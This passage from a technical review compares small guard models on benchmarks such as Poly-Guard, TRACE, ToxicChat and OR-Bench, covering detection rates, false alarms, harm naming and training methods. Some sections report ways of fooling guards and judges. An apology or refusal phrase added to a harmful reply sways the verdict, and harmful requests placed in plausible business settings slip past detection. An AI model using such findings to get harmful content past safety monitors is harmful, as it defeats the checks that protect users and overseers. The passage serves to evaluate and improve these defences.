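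The labels are also open to question. A prompt counts as unsafe because Mistral wrote it when instructed to be harmful. Whether a request that shows little critical thinking is unsafe depends on the school. Kong acknowledges that the definition of unsafe content remains vague and recommends involving teachers.

The study shows that developers shouldn't rely on an unmodified Llama Guard to moderate a homework assistant, but it doesn't show that the guards are unable to recognise cheating. Meta lets developers edit the default categories, so a useful next test would be to add one for academic dishonesty and rerun the same 130 prompts. If the guards then caught the maths test but still allowed the science questions, policy would explain the first miss and context the second.

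### Rules for banks, courts and employers

Many organisations have rules that go well beyond general safety. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including social media, finance, law, education and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. They had language models with weak safety training write texts that break each rule, then had a model change each text as little as possible to make its purpose harmless. The resulting dataset has more than 100,000 items, and its harmless items share much of their wording with the unsafe ones.

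Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards in their default configurations, so the guards' prompts did not contain the rules they were tested against. The table shows detection rates for some of the guards, with messaging platforms representing social media. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

| Guard | Social media | GDPR | Finance | Law | Education | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
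| WildGuard | 85.1% | 90.2% | 77.1% | 63.8% | 65.2% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 3.4% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 23.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.4% | 24.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 19.0% | 69.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 44.1% | 52.9% | 44.6% | 46.8% | 43.9% | 53.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.6% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 12.6% | 51.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 40.0% |
| MD-Judge 1 | 1.2% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 12.8% |

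Llama Guard 4's results largely follow its policy. Its list of crimes includes hacking and fraud, and it caught most of the unsafe texts in cybersecurity and finance. It caught almost none of the GDPR violations, many of which concern matters its privacy category doesn't mention, such as consent and data retention. Policy coverage can't be the only factor, though, because the older Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of the same violations.

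WildGuard's high rates came with more false alarms. On the texts based on Instagram's rules, it flagged 38% of the harmless versions, compared with 16% for Llama Guard 4.

ShieldGemma 2B scored zero on finance and law, where the 9B version caught only 1% to 2%. A guard that never raises a flag may be set up wrongly, but the 2B version flagged 40% of the cybersecurity texts, so the software could evidently read its verdicts. A gap in the policy is a plausible cause of the low scores on finance and law.

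ShieldGemma 2B caught 3.5% of the texts that break YouTube's hate-speech rules, while the 9B version caught 97%. But the 2B version caught 65% of hate speech in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. Its 3.5% result therefore seems more likely to come from a difference in the prompt or the threshold than from an inability to recognise hate speech.

The evidence for a faulty set-up is even stronger with MD-Judge 1, which flagged almost nothing in most domains, whether harmless or unsafe. Yet when Stranisci and colleagues ran what appears to be the same version on web sentences about men selected by simple filters, it flagged 31% of them, though most were not written to be harmful.

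Llama Guard 3 1B has no scores of zero, but its results are just as suspicious. It caught 44% of the unsafe texts based on the rules of X, formerly Twitter, and flagged 45% of the harmless ones. Its detection rate is also nearly the same in every domain, as it would be if it flagged texts at random. Flagging about 45% of texts at random would give an F1 of about 47 on balanced data, which is almost exactly what this guard scored on messaging platforms. It reached an accuracy of at least 67% in Kong's study, so it can do better than this. Kang and colleagues' finding that it outscores the 8B version is therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size.

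Poly-Guard offers some evidence about implied harm. Among the guards that worked reasonably well, 12 of 14 in the code domain and 13 of 14 in cybersecurity had a higher F1 on conversations than on single texts. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the extra context. A conversation may also contain a response that spells out the harm, which would make the text easier to judge, apart from any added context.

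### Misses under a guard's own policy

The cleanest way to remove disagreement about policy is to test a guard on items labelled under its own policy. Meta did this for Llama Guard 4, and declined to publish comparisons with other companies' guards because their policies differ. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, a copy of Meta's model card, lists a 69% detection rate and an 11% false-alarm rate for English.

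In Meta's own test, Llama Guard 4 has the same false-alarm rate as in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, but its miss rate is 31% instead of 67%. Differences in policy and labels probably explain part of that gap. The gap doesn't measure their effect precisely, because Meta also tested responses instead of prompts and gave each harm category equal weight. Another organisation's policy can't explain the remaining 31%, because Meta itself labelled those responses unsafe.

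## When a model flags the right item, does it know what is wrong with it?

Neither the detection rate nor accuracy shows whether a guard flagged a text for the right reason.

The reason for a flag matters because it often determines what the software should do next. A developer might block a request for a weapon, add a warning to advice about medication, and show a helpline number to a user who mentions suicide. If the guard model flags the suicidal message but labels it as violence, the software may block the message instead of showing the helpline number.

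Flagging content for the wrong reason also makes a guard less reliable on new content. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a guard wrongly flagged prompts that used words such as "charge" and "punish" figuratively. Reacting to those words can also lead a guard to flag a real threat correctly, but it won't help the guard catch a threat in milder language.

### Sorting texts about distress

*Comparative performance of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025) tested both judging whether a text is unsafe and naming the harm in it, on the same kind of material. The study used GPT-3.5 to turn each post from five public datasets on stress, depression and related subjects into three short scenes. The safe scene was hopeful. The borderline scene showed distress without explicit harm, such as a person curled up alone in a dark room. The unsafe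 scene contained a concrete element from one of the six harm categories in the first Llama Guard. This gave 15,869 texts of each kind.

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned Llama models, all compressed to 4 bits per weight. In the three-way task, a model had to label each text safe, borderline or unsafe. In the harm-naming task, it had to flag an unsafe text and choose the right category from the six. The models did each task with instructions only (zero-shot) and with a few labelled examples in the prompt (few-shot).

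| Model | Three-way, zero-shot | Three-way, few-shot | Naming, zero-shot | Naming, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5% | 80.3% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.9% | 78.0% | 29.0% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 80.6% | 43.2% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.1% | 87.4% | 58.2% | 73.5% |

Random guessing would score 33% on the three-way task, and the three smaller models did equally poorly without examples. With examples, the 1B model rose to 80.3%, well above the 70B model's score without them.

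Part of the problem was probably the "borderline" class, whose limits are hard to guess from its name. A model that never used it but sorted everything else perfectly would score 66.7%, about the same as the 70B model. The examples may also have taught the models to sort by tone, since GPT-3.5 wrote the safe texts to be hopeful, the borderline ones to be sad and the unsafe ones to be explicit. Pinzuti and colleagues acknowledge that these style differences may have inflated the scores.

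### A perfect score for one harm

The 1B model scored zero on naming the harm, which is too low to be explained by bad guessing. With equal numbers of texts in the six categories, a model that named the same category every time would score about 17%. The study's preprint, *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), includes the code that read the answers, and this code looks for a category only after finding the verdict "unsafe". The 1B model therefore probably called the texts safe or answered in a form the code couldn't read, so its zero is weak evidence of whether it could tell one harm from another.

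The 1B model's few-shot score in the preprint, 17.6%, is about what it would get by always naming one category. (The published table gives 20.8%, and slightly different few-shot scores for the other models too.) In all five preprint runs, the model scored 100% on suicide and self-harm but 0% on violence and on controlled substances. A model that answered "suicide" to everything would get the same three scores, though Pinzuti and colleagues describe the 1B model's suicide detection as perfect.

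The published version has different few-shot results for the same three categories. The 1B model averaged 87% on suicide and 26% on violence, with standard deviations of 30 and 37 percentage points across the five runs, and still scored zero on controlled substances. Such large variation suggests that the category it chose most often changed from run to run.

The larger models may have overused the suicide category too. Without examples, the 3B, 8B and 70B models named suicide correctly almost every time, but they recognised controlled substances in only 4%, 11% and 24% of cases.

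Some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable. The instructions to GPT-3.5 listed a person holding a gun to their own head as an example of the weapons category, and one of the few-shot examples assigned a person crying beside crushed pills to controlled substances. "Suicide and self-harm" would fit both scenes, and a developer who wants to offer help would probably prefer it. Weapons was also the lowest-scoring category for the 3B, 8B and 70B models when they were given examples. Three psychotherapists in training reviewed 210 of the texts and agreed with about 85% of the labels, so some of the models' disagreements may be legitimate.

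### What fine-tuning recovered

Pinzuti and colleagues fine-tuned only the 1B model. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the result on the three categories with the most data. For comparison, they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller and older language model.

| Category | 1B, few-shot | 1B, fine-tuned | 70B, few-shot | DistilBERT, trained |
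|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 26% | 99% | 80% | 96% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 87% | 81% | 97% | 79% |
| Controlled substances | 0% | 78% | 69% | 77% |

Fine-tuning raised the 1B model's average from 38% to 86%, slightly above the 70B model's 82%. Its suicide score fell, but its "suicide" label became more informative because the model no longer gives that label to most other texts.

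This is good evidence that a 1B model can learn to name these three harms in texts of this kind, but weaker evidence that the model understands them. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and the test texts from the same instructions, and DistilBERT did nearly as well, so typical wording may be enough to identify the category. Whether the fine-tuned model can name the other three harms is unknown, because the dataset contained only 105 texts on weapons, 65 on sexual content and 30 on criminal planning.

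Guard models with broader training can still be poor at identifying the type of harm. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) measured F1 for each of seven harm categories. Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.556 in its 8B version and 0.545 in its 1B version. All the models compared did poorly on the same three categories, including sensitive information. The paper suggests that the category definitions are at fault.

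### Asking a model to stand by its reasons

A model can also explain a verdict in its own words. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked three Llama models and Ministral 8B whether texts were toxic and why. They then showed each model its own reasons and asked whether it needed additional reasons to justify its verdict.

The models' first answers generally looked plausible, but only Llama 70B consistently answered that its reasons were enough, doing so in more than 90% of cases. Llama 8B did so for about 40% to 60% of the texts, yet it added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Llama 3B and Ministral 8B often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

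If a model had called a text toxic, the researchers also asked whether each reason would be enough on its own. They scored the answer as

RS = *w* × *C* × (1 − *I*)

where *w* is 1 if the model says the reason is sufficient, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it says no. *C* is the model's confidence in that answer, and *I* measures how confident and how new any added reasons are. Llama 8B averaged 0.36, Llama 70B 0.10, and Llama 3B and Ministral 8B 0.04.

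The 70B model's low score may not be a fault. Mothilal and colleagues assume that any single reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient, but a reason such as "it uses strong language" may support the verdict without being enough on its own. The smaller models' irrelevant replies are a more serious problem, though those models may have failed to follow a complicated instruction. The study measured whether the explanations were consistent, not whether they were correct.

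### An apology in front of a harmful reply

Changing something that has no bearing on safety is another way to find out what a verdict depends on. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) did this with 11 models acting as judges. Each judge saw two replies to the same prompt and had to say which was safer or call a tie. In one test, the replies were identical except that one opened with an apology and a refusal. In another, one reply was a longer paraphrase of the other.

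The correct answer was always a tie. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a judge chose the altered reply than the original. The ideal is 0, and a negative number means the judge chose the original more often. The "first place" column shows its preference for whichever reply came first. The last column shows how often the judge agreed with human raters on ordinary pairs of replies.

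| Judge | Apology | Longer wording | First place | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +1 | +64 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +8 | +9 | 71% |
| Command R | −49 | +8 | −36 | 62% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −25 | +5 | 67% |

Llama 3 8B is the only small or mid-sized open model among the 11 judges. Apologies swayed it strongly, though less than they swayed Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and longer wording had almost no effect. Its largest bias was towards the first reply, which resembles the preference for one answer letter that may have distorted Llama 3.1 8B's results in Safety-Flag.

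Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a more realistic test, in which the two replies came from different models. Adding apologies to one model's replies raised its win rate by 12 points with Llama 3 8B as the judge and by 6 points with Llama 3 70B. The smaller judge was more sensitive in four of the five model families. Longer wording changed no judge's results by more than about 2 points.

Agreement with human raters did not predict resistance to these changes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people more often than Command R Plus did, but an apology nearly always swayed its judgement and almost never swayed Command R Plus's. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe replies in a dataset contain an apology, a judge can agree with the human labels by recognising apologies, but it will then do badly on data without them.

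Guard models, which flag single replies rather than choose the safer of two, have a similar weakness. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that inserting a refusal phrase into a harmful response can change a guard's verdict to harmless, and that smaller versions of a guard are generally more vulnerable.

### Agreement on violence, disagreement on advice

Judges also differ in what they count as a reason. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models rate GPT-4o mini's replies to two sets of prompts. The first set, of 56, concerned overt harms such as violence and crime. The second, of 300, asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

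The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. On whether a reply in English was safe, alpha was 0.60 for overt harm and −0.04 for advice and decisions. The judges gave matching verdicts on 74% of the advice items, but "safe" was such a common verdict that they would have matched about as often by chance.

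Much of this looks like a difference in policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while other judges accepted them. The study has no ground-truth labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

Some of the inconsistency occurred within a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini sometimes predicted a person's credit score without warning that the figure might be wrong. In one case, Gemini rated the English reply safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lack of a warning. Gemini also sometimes described a safety problem in its comments on helpfulness or warnings but still rated the reply safe.

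Of the six judges, Gemma 3 27B is the smallest whose size is public. The developers of GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash haven't published theirs. The results therefore don't directly measure how an open 1B or 8B judge would do, but they show that even these widely used models can't supply a reliable standard for harmful advice.

### Similar totals, different images

Two models can flag about the same number of items but differ on which ones are unsafe and why. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained an image guard of the same name from LLaVA, an open model that takes images as well as text, and ran both models on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet. LLaVA flagged about 23,000 images and LlavaGuard about 20,000, but LLaVA flagged only 22% of the images that LlavaGuard called unsafe, or roughly 4,400. LLaVA also assigned most images to one category,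 hate and harassment, while LlavaGuard used all nine categories.

Comparing two models with each other doesn't show whether either is correct. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), four image classifiers judged the same 7.94 million images, and the share they flagged ranged from 1.2% for LlavaGuard to 12.8% for Llama Guard 3. An image that LlavaGuard passes is not necessarily safe.

Helff and colleagues' test on human-labeled images is better evidence. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA caught 29% of the unsafe images, while the LlavaGuard model of the same size caught 91% with higher precision. LlavaGuard had an advantage because its training images came from the same collection and were labeled by the same annotators.

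The same study directly tested whether models flag images for the right reason by rewriting the policy to allow the harm shown in unsafe images, which made "safe" the correct answer. Judging from the published scores, LlavaGuard 7B gave that answer in 89% of cases. ImageGuard, another image guard, had caught 83% of unsafe images but accepted only 17% of the newly permitted ones. It had let through the same share before, so the new policy seems to have made no difference to its verdicts. LLaVA accepted 72%, but it had already passed 71% of unsafe images under the original policy.

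LlavaGuard also writes a rationale after giving its rating and category. Human reviewers agreed with 88% of its ratings, 87% of its categories and 81% of its rationales. For training, Helff and colleagues had a model write rationales to fit ratings and categories that people had already chosen. LlavaGuard thus learned to justify a verdict, so a convincing rationale doesn't prove that the stated reason led to the verdict.

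### Do noticing, judging and naming improve together?

Flagging unsafe text and naming the harm in it can improve separately. With examples in the prompt, Llama 1B and 8B both scored about 80% on the three-way task, but the 8B model named the right harm in 67% of cases, while the 1B model did hardly better than chance. A developer who saw only the three-way scores would have no reason to prefer the larger model. The naming task also required the model to flag the text first, in a different format, so the gap may not be entirely due to differences in naming ability.

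Training can improve all three at once if the data cover all three. After fine-tuning, the 1B Llama model named harms it had almost never named before, and LlavaGuard was trained on ratings, categories and altered policies together. Both models were tested on items much like those in their training data.

A developer whose software responds differently to different harms needs to test the guard's category labels as well as its safe/unsafe verdicts. The test should count how often the guard gives each label to texts from every other category, because a perfect score on suicide means little if the guard also labels texts about violence and drugs as "suicide".

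## Does a larger model, or training for the task, close the gap?

A developer whose small guard makes too many mistakes can switch to a larger model or train the small one on examples of the task. Training usually helps more. A trained TinyLlama ranks toxic chats almost as well as a trained model seven times its size, and some guards with under a billion parameters score within a few points of guards ten times larger. These gains are less reliable on policies, languages and wording that the training examples did not cover.

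### Two sizes of the same guard

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on English and Chinese prompts. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, had an F1 of 66.5, while Alibaba's smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion, had 85.5. This doesn't show that fewer parameters help, because the two guards also differ in harm policy, training data and underlying model, any of which could matter more than size. Harsh and colleagues found that size and detection were only weakly related among 14 guards, but their comparison has the same problem.

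Two sizes of the same guard make a better comparison because they usually share a policy and a developer. But two tests of the same pairs gave opposite results. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks from public collections, and most of the harmless ones were ordinary chatbot messages. Wu and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and Aramco took unsafe prompts from S-Eval, a collection of attacks, and safe ones from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Three large language models labelled the 1,993 prompts by majority vote, marking 57% as unsafe.

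| Guard | Accuracy (Young) | F1 on prompts (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 48.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 73.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 49.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 60.5 |

Young suggests that smaller guards may overfit less to their training data. For Llama Guard 3, the published rates support a simpler explanation, which is that the smaller version flags more prompts. This raises its accuracy because 64.7% of the test prompts are harmful. The 1B version caught 57.6% of the harmful prompts and correctly passed 64.1% of the harmless ones, while the 8B version caught 21.8% and passed 97.3%. The detection rate minus the false-positive rate is about 22 points for the 1B version and 19 for the 8B version, so they distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about equally well. Flagging every prompt would have given higher accuracy than seven of the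 ten guards achieved.

The ShieldGemma result may depend on the prompt template. Young also ran the 2B version with seven templates, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. That range is almost three times the gap between the 2B and 9B versions.

The TRACE figures for these pairs are no more reliable. Flagging 42% of the prompts at random would match Llama Guard 3 1B's F1 of 48.4. Wu and colleagues also report that both ShieldGemma guards had a much higher false-alarm rate than miss rate. For the 2B version, which had an F1 of 49.4, that is possible only if it flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the unsafe ones. Young and Hu both found the opposite pattern, in which ShieldGemma passed about 95% of harmless texts and missed at least half of the harmful ones. This reversal suggests a difference in set-up rather than an effect of size.

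Guards that clearly worked in the test are better evidence. The next table gives their F1 in TRACE on prompts, responses and reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a question before answering). PolyGuard is a multilingual guard, unrelated to the Poly-Guard benchmark by Kang and colleagues.

| Guard | Prompts | Responses | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 85.5 | 81.5 | 71.8 |
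| Qwen3Guard 4B | 88.3 | 83.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 83.6 | 75.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 88.2 | 81.7 | 76.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 83.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 |

The larger version never does worse, but on prompts the gain ranges from almost nothing for YuFeng-XGuard to about eight points for PolyGuard. YuFeng-XGuard and PolyGuard gain much more on responses and reasoning traces. Longer texts may be harder to judge because a harmful passage can be surrounded by harmless ones. These results give a developer little reason to use an 8-billion-parameter model for checking short prompts.

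### From public prompts to new ones

Young's test also included 145 newly written prompts. Most of them place a harmful request in a plausible business or research setting and avoid alarming words. Qwen3Guard 8B was 91.0% accurate on the 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts or on very similar ones, though the test can't prove it.

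Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a guard that labels nearly every prompt safe loses accuracy on the new set even if its detection rate stays the same. The table gives detection rates as ranges because they are calculated from the published accuracies, which don't show how each guard did on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

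| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard missed a much larger share of the unsafe prompts in the new set. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about the same share in both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of safe and unsafe prompts.

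Young recommends IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as the guard model that generalises best, but its accuracy is steady partly because some of its output was unreadable. It flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so it must have given no usable verdict on the remaining 38%. In 11% of cases it wrote a long conversational reply, sometimes with harmful content, instead of classifying the prompt.

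The new set is small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Young wrote it expecting the prompts to be hard to detect. Some of them, such as a question about database access from someone claiming to be a supplier, could be innocent in another setting. But Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell by about 55 points, which is too large a drop to be sampling error.

### Adding a guard to TinyLlama

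Earlier results suggested that training can matter more than size. A fine-tuned 1B Llama matched a prompted 70B model at naming three kinds of harm, and training Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering was associated with far fewer false alarms. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama itself to detect harmful content. The Samsung team wanted a guard for phones, which may not have enough memory for both a chat model and a separate guard.

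LoRA-Guard adds a classifier to a chat model that is already on the device:

1. The chat model's embedding φ turns the tokens of a text *x* into vectors, and its layers *f* turn those vectors into a representation of the text. An output head, *h*_chat, converts the representation into scores for the next token: *h*_chat(*f*(φ(*x*))).
2. The developer freezes these weights and adds low-rank adapters. An adapter consists of two small matrices, **A** (*m* × *r*) and **B** (*r* × *n*), attached to an existing weight matrix **W** (*m* × *n*). With the adapter on, the layer uses **W** + (α/*r*)**AB** instead of **W**, where α is a fixed scaling constant.
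3. The developer adds a second output head, *h*_guard, which gives a harmfulness score or one score per harm category instead of text.
4. Training on labelled examples changes only the adapters and the new head.
5. To check a text, the software switches on the adapters and the guard head, computing *h*_guard(*f*′(φ(*x*))), where *f*′ is the set of layers with adapters. To chat, it switches both off.

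The adapters are small because *r*, called the rank, is small. If **W** is 2,048 by 2,048 and *r* is 8, the two added matrices contain 32,768 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in **W**. The TinyLlama guard adds 4.5 million parameters in total, or 0.4% of the model, while Llama Guard adds a separate model of 6.7 billion. The chat model's answers stay the same. The guard's head outputs scores, so it can't produce a refusal or a rambling answer. The guard still needs its own pass through the layers, so this design saves more memory than computing time.

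Elesedy and colleagues trained their LoRA-Guard models on 4,096 conversations from ToxicChat, each a prompt with its response, and tested them on 5,083 others. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold falls. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the share of toxic items, about 0.07 here, for a random one. The table gives the median of three training runs for each LoRA-Guard model.

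| Guard | Trained on ToxicChat | AUPRC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard, TinyLlama 1.1B | yes | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 2 7B | yes | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3 8B | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| T5-large, 0.7B | yes | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 7B, fully fine-tuned | yes | 0.81 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 7B | no | 0.63 | – | – |

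Llama Guard's score of 0.63 is a poor benchmark for the TinyLlama guard, because Llama Guard had not trained on ToxicChat and follows a different policy. After training on ToxicChat, Llama Guard's score rose to 0.81, which closes most of the gap. Comparing the three sizes of LoRA-Guard model is fairer, because all three had the same training examples. TinyLlama's AUPRC is 0.02 below Llama 3 8B's, while its own three runs differed by 0.03. T5-large, an older and smaller language model, did equally well.

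At the chosen threshold, about three in ten of the TinyLlama guard's flags were false. Its false-alarm rate was only about 3%, because so few of the test items are toxic. The classifier that Hu, Piet and colleagues built on TinyLlama's first-token scores caught a similar share of ToxicChat's toxic prompts, 89%, but with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

A model can rank prompts well by harmfulness and still miss many harmful ones because its threshold is too high. When Elesedy and colleagues trained and tested TinyLlama on OpenAI's moderation dataset, its AUPRC was 0.83, about the same as Llama Guard's 0.82. But it caught only 44% of the harmful prompts, compared with Llama Guard's 73%, at almost equal precision. Given TinyLlama's high AUPRC, lowering the threshold would probably catch many of the prompts it missed, without further training.

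### How Meta made a one-billion-parameter guard

Meta built Llama Guard 3 1B by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.2 1B to output verdicts and categories. Fedorov and colleagues report that, to train the compressed version, Meta reused the first Llama Guard's data for English and added human-written and model-generated conversations for other languages.

Fedorov and colleagues then made a version small enough for a phone. They cut the number of layers from 16 to 12, removing those that changed the text's representation least, and narrowed the rest. They also stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, and used the rounded weights during training so that the model could adjust to the lost precision. Finally, they used distillation, training the small model to match the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. Distillation added 1.3 points of F1 compared with ordinary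 fine-tuning.

Meta tested the result on its own dataset. The last two columns average the published figures for eight other languages.

| Model | Size | F1, English | False-alarm rate, English | F1, other languages | False-alarm rate, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% | 0.888 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% | 0.854 | 8.1% |
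| Llama Guard 3 1B, compressed | 0.4 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% | 0.845 | 10.9% |
| GPT-4, prompted | unpublished | 0.805 | 15.2% | 0.741 | 17.2% |

Both 1B guards beat GPT-4, which is strong evidence that training for the task matters more than size, at least on Meta's policy and data. Size still matters within the guard family, since the 8B guard raised about half as many false alarms as the 1B one.

Compression did no harm in English, but it did in several other languages. The false-alarm rate rose in six of the eight languages, including from 1.2% to 7.2% in French and from 6.0% to 13.5% in German. According to the paper's text, the compressed guard matched or beat the original's F1 in five of these languages, but the paper's table shows four. A developer who checked only the English scores would miss the extra false alarms in French.

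### What half a million examples taught HaloGuard

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a 0.8-billion-parameter guard from their company, Astroware AI. It scores a response token by token, so software can stop a harmful response partway through. In Astroware's own test, published in November 2026, the guard averaged an F1 of 83.6 on six English benchmarks, equal to the averages Alibaba reported for Qwen3Guard 4B and 8B.

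The first version did much worse, with an F1 of 72.8, even though it had trained on 478,532 responses. To find out why, Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. The guard flagged only the unsafe response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. Its classifications evidently depended mostly on the prompt, not the response. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so it had rarely needed the rest of the response to identify them.

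Adding more examples did not automatically fix this. When the team added 19,033 borderline responses labelled safe, without matching unsafe ones, the false-alarm rate halved but the detection rate fell by 17 points. They then tried matched pairs in which the safe and unsafe responses came from different language models. The guard got 88% of the test pairs right, but its benchmark F1 rose by only 0.16. Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

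For the final version, the same language model wrote both responses in each pair, and about half of the unsafe responses began with harmless text. The researchers trained a copy of the guard on these 106,043 responses and averaged its weights with the original's. Across the six benchmarks, the false-alarm rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3% and the miss rate from 30.2% to 19.5%. Changing the threshold alone can't reduce both rates, so the guard must have become better at distinguishing safe from unsafe content.

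The final score probably somewhat overstates the guard's performance. Lenin and colleagues designed the extra training data partly by studying the guard's errors on the same six benchmarks, although they excluded the benchmark items from the data. They also took the competing guards' scores from other reports. The guard still missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuard's test set.

### Equal F1, very different false alarms

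*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), also published in November, makes a more direct comparison. Exstill, their company, designs chips for small models and trained two guards, Polyglot-DC1-Guard and Polyglot-DC2-Guard. The paper compares these with four public guards on the same 72,229 items in six languages. The last two columns show how often each guard flagged harmless prompts that sound harmful, taken from PHTest and the thousand hardest items in OR-Bench.

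| Guard | Parameters | F1, English prompts | F1, English responses | False alarms, PHTest | False alarms, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard | 1.7B | 88.0 | 82.6 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard | 4B | 88.9 | 83.5 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 88.1 | 82.2 | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 89.9 | 83.7 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 75.8 | 68.1 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
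| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20B | 86.3 | 80.8 | 17.8% | 90.5% |

Polyglot-DC2-Guard and Qwen3Guard 4B score within one point of each other on F1, but on OR-Bench one flags 7% of harmless prompts and the other 82%. The benchmarks behind the F1 scores apparently contain too few harmless prompts of this kind to show the difference. The larger Polyglot guard scores only about a point higher on F1 than the smaller one, but it raises half as many false alarms on both PHTest and OR-Bench. The larger Qwen3Guard model raises fewer false alarms than the smaller one on PHTest but more on OR-Bench, so a larger model doesn't reliably fix over-flagging.

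The F1 scores slightly favor the Polyglot and Qwen guards, which can give a "controversial" verdict. Manohararajah and Thangarasa counted these verdicts as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gave the better score, as the Qwen Team did. Llama Guard 4 has no such verdict.

### Reading the policy at run time

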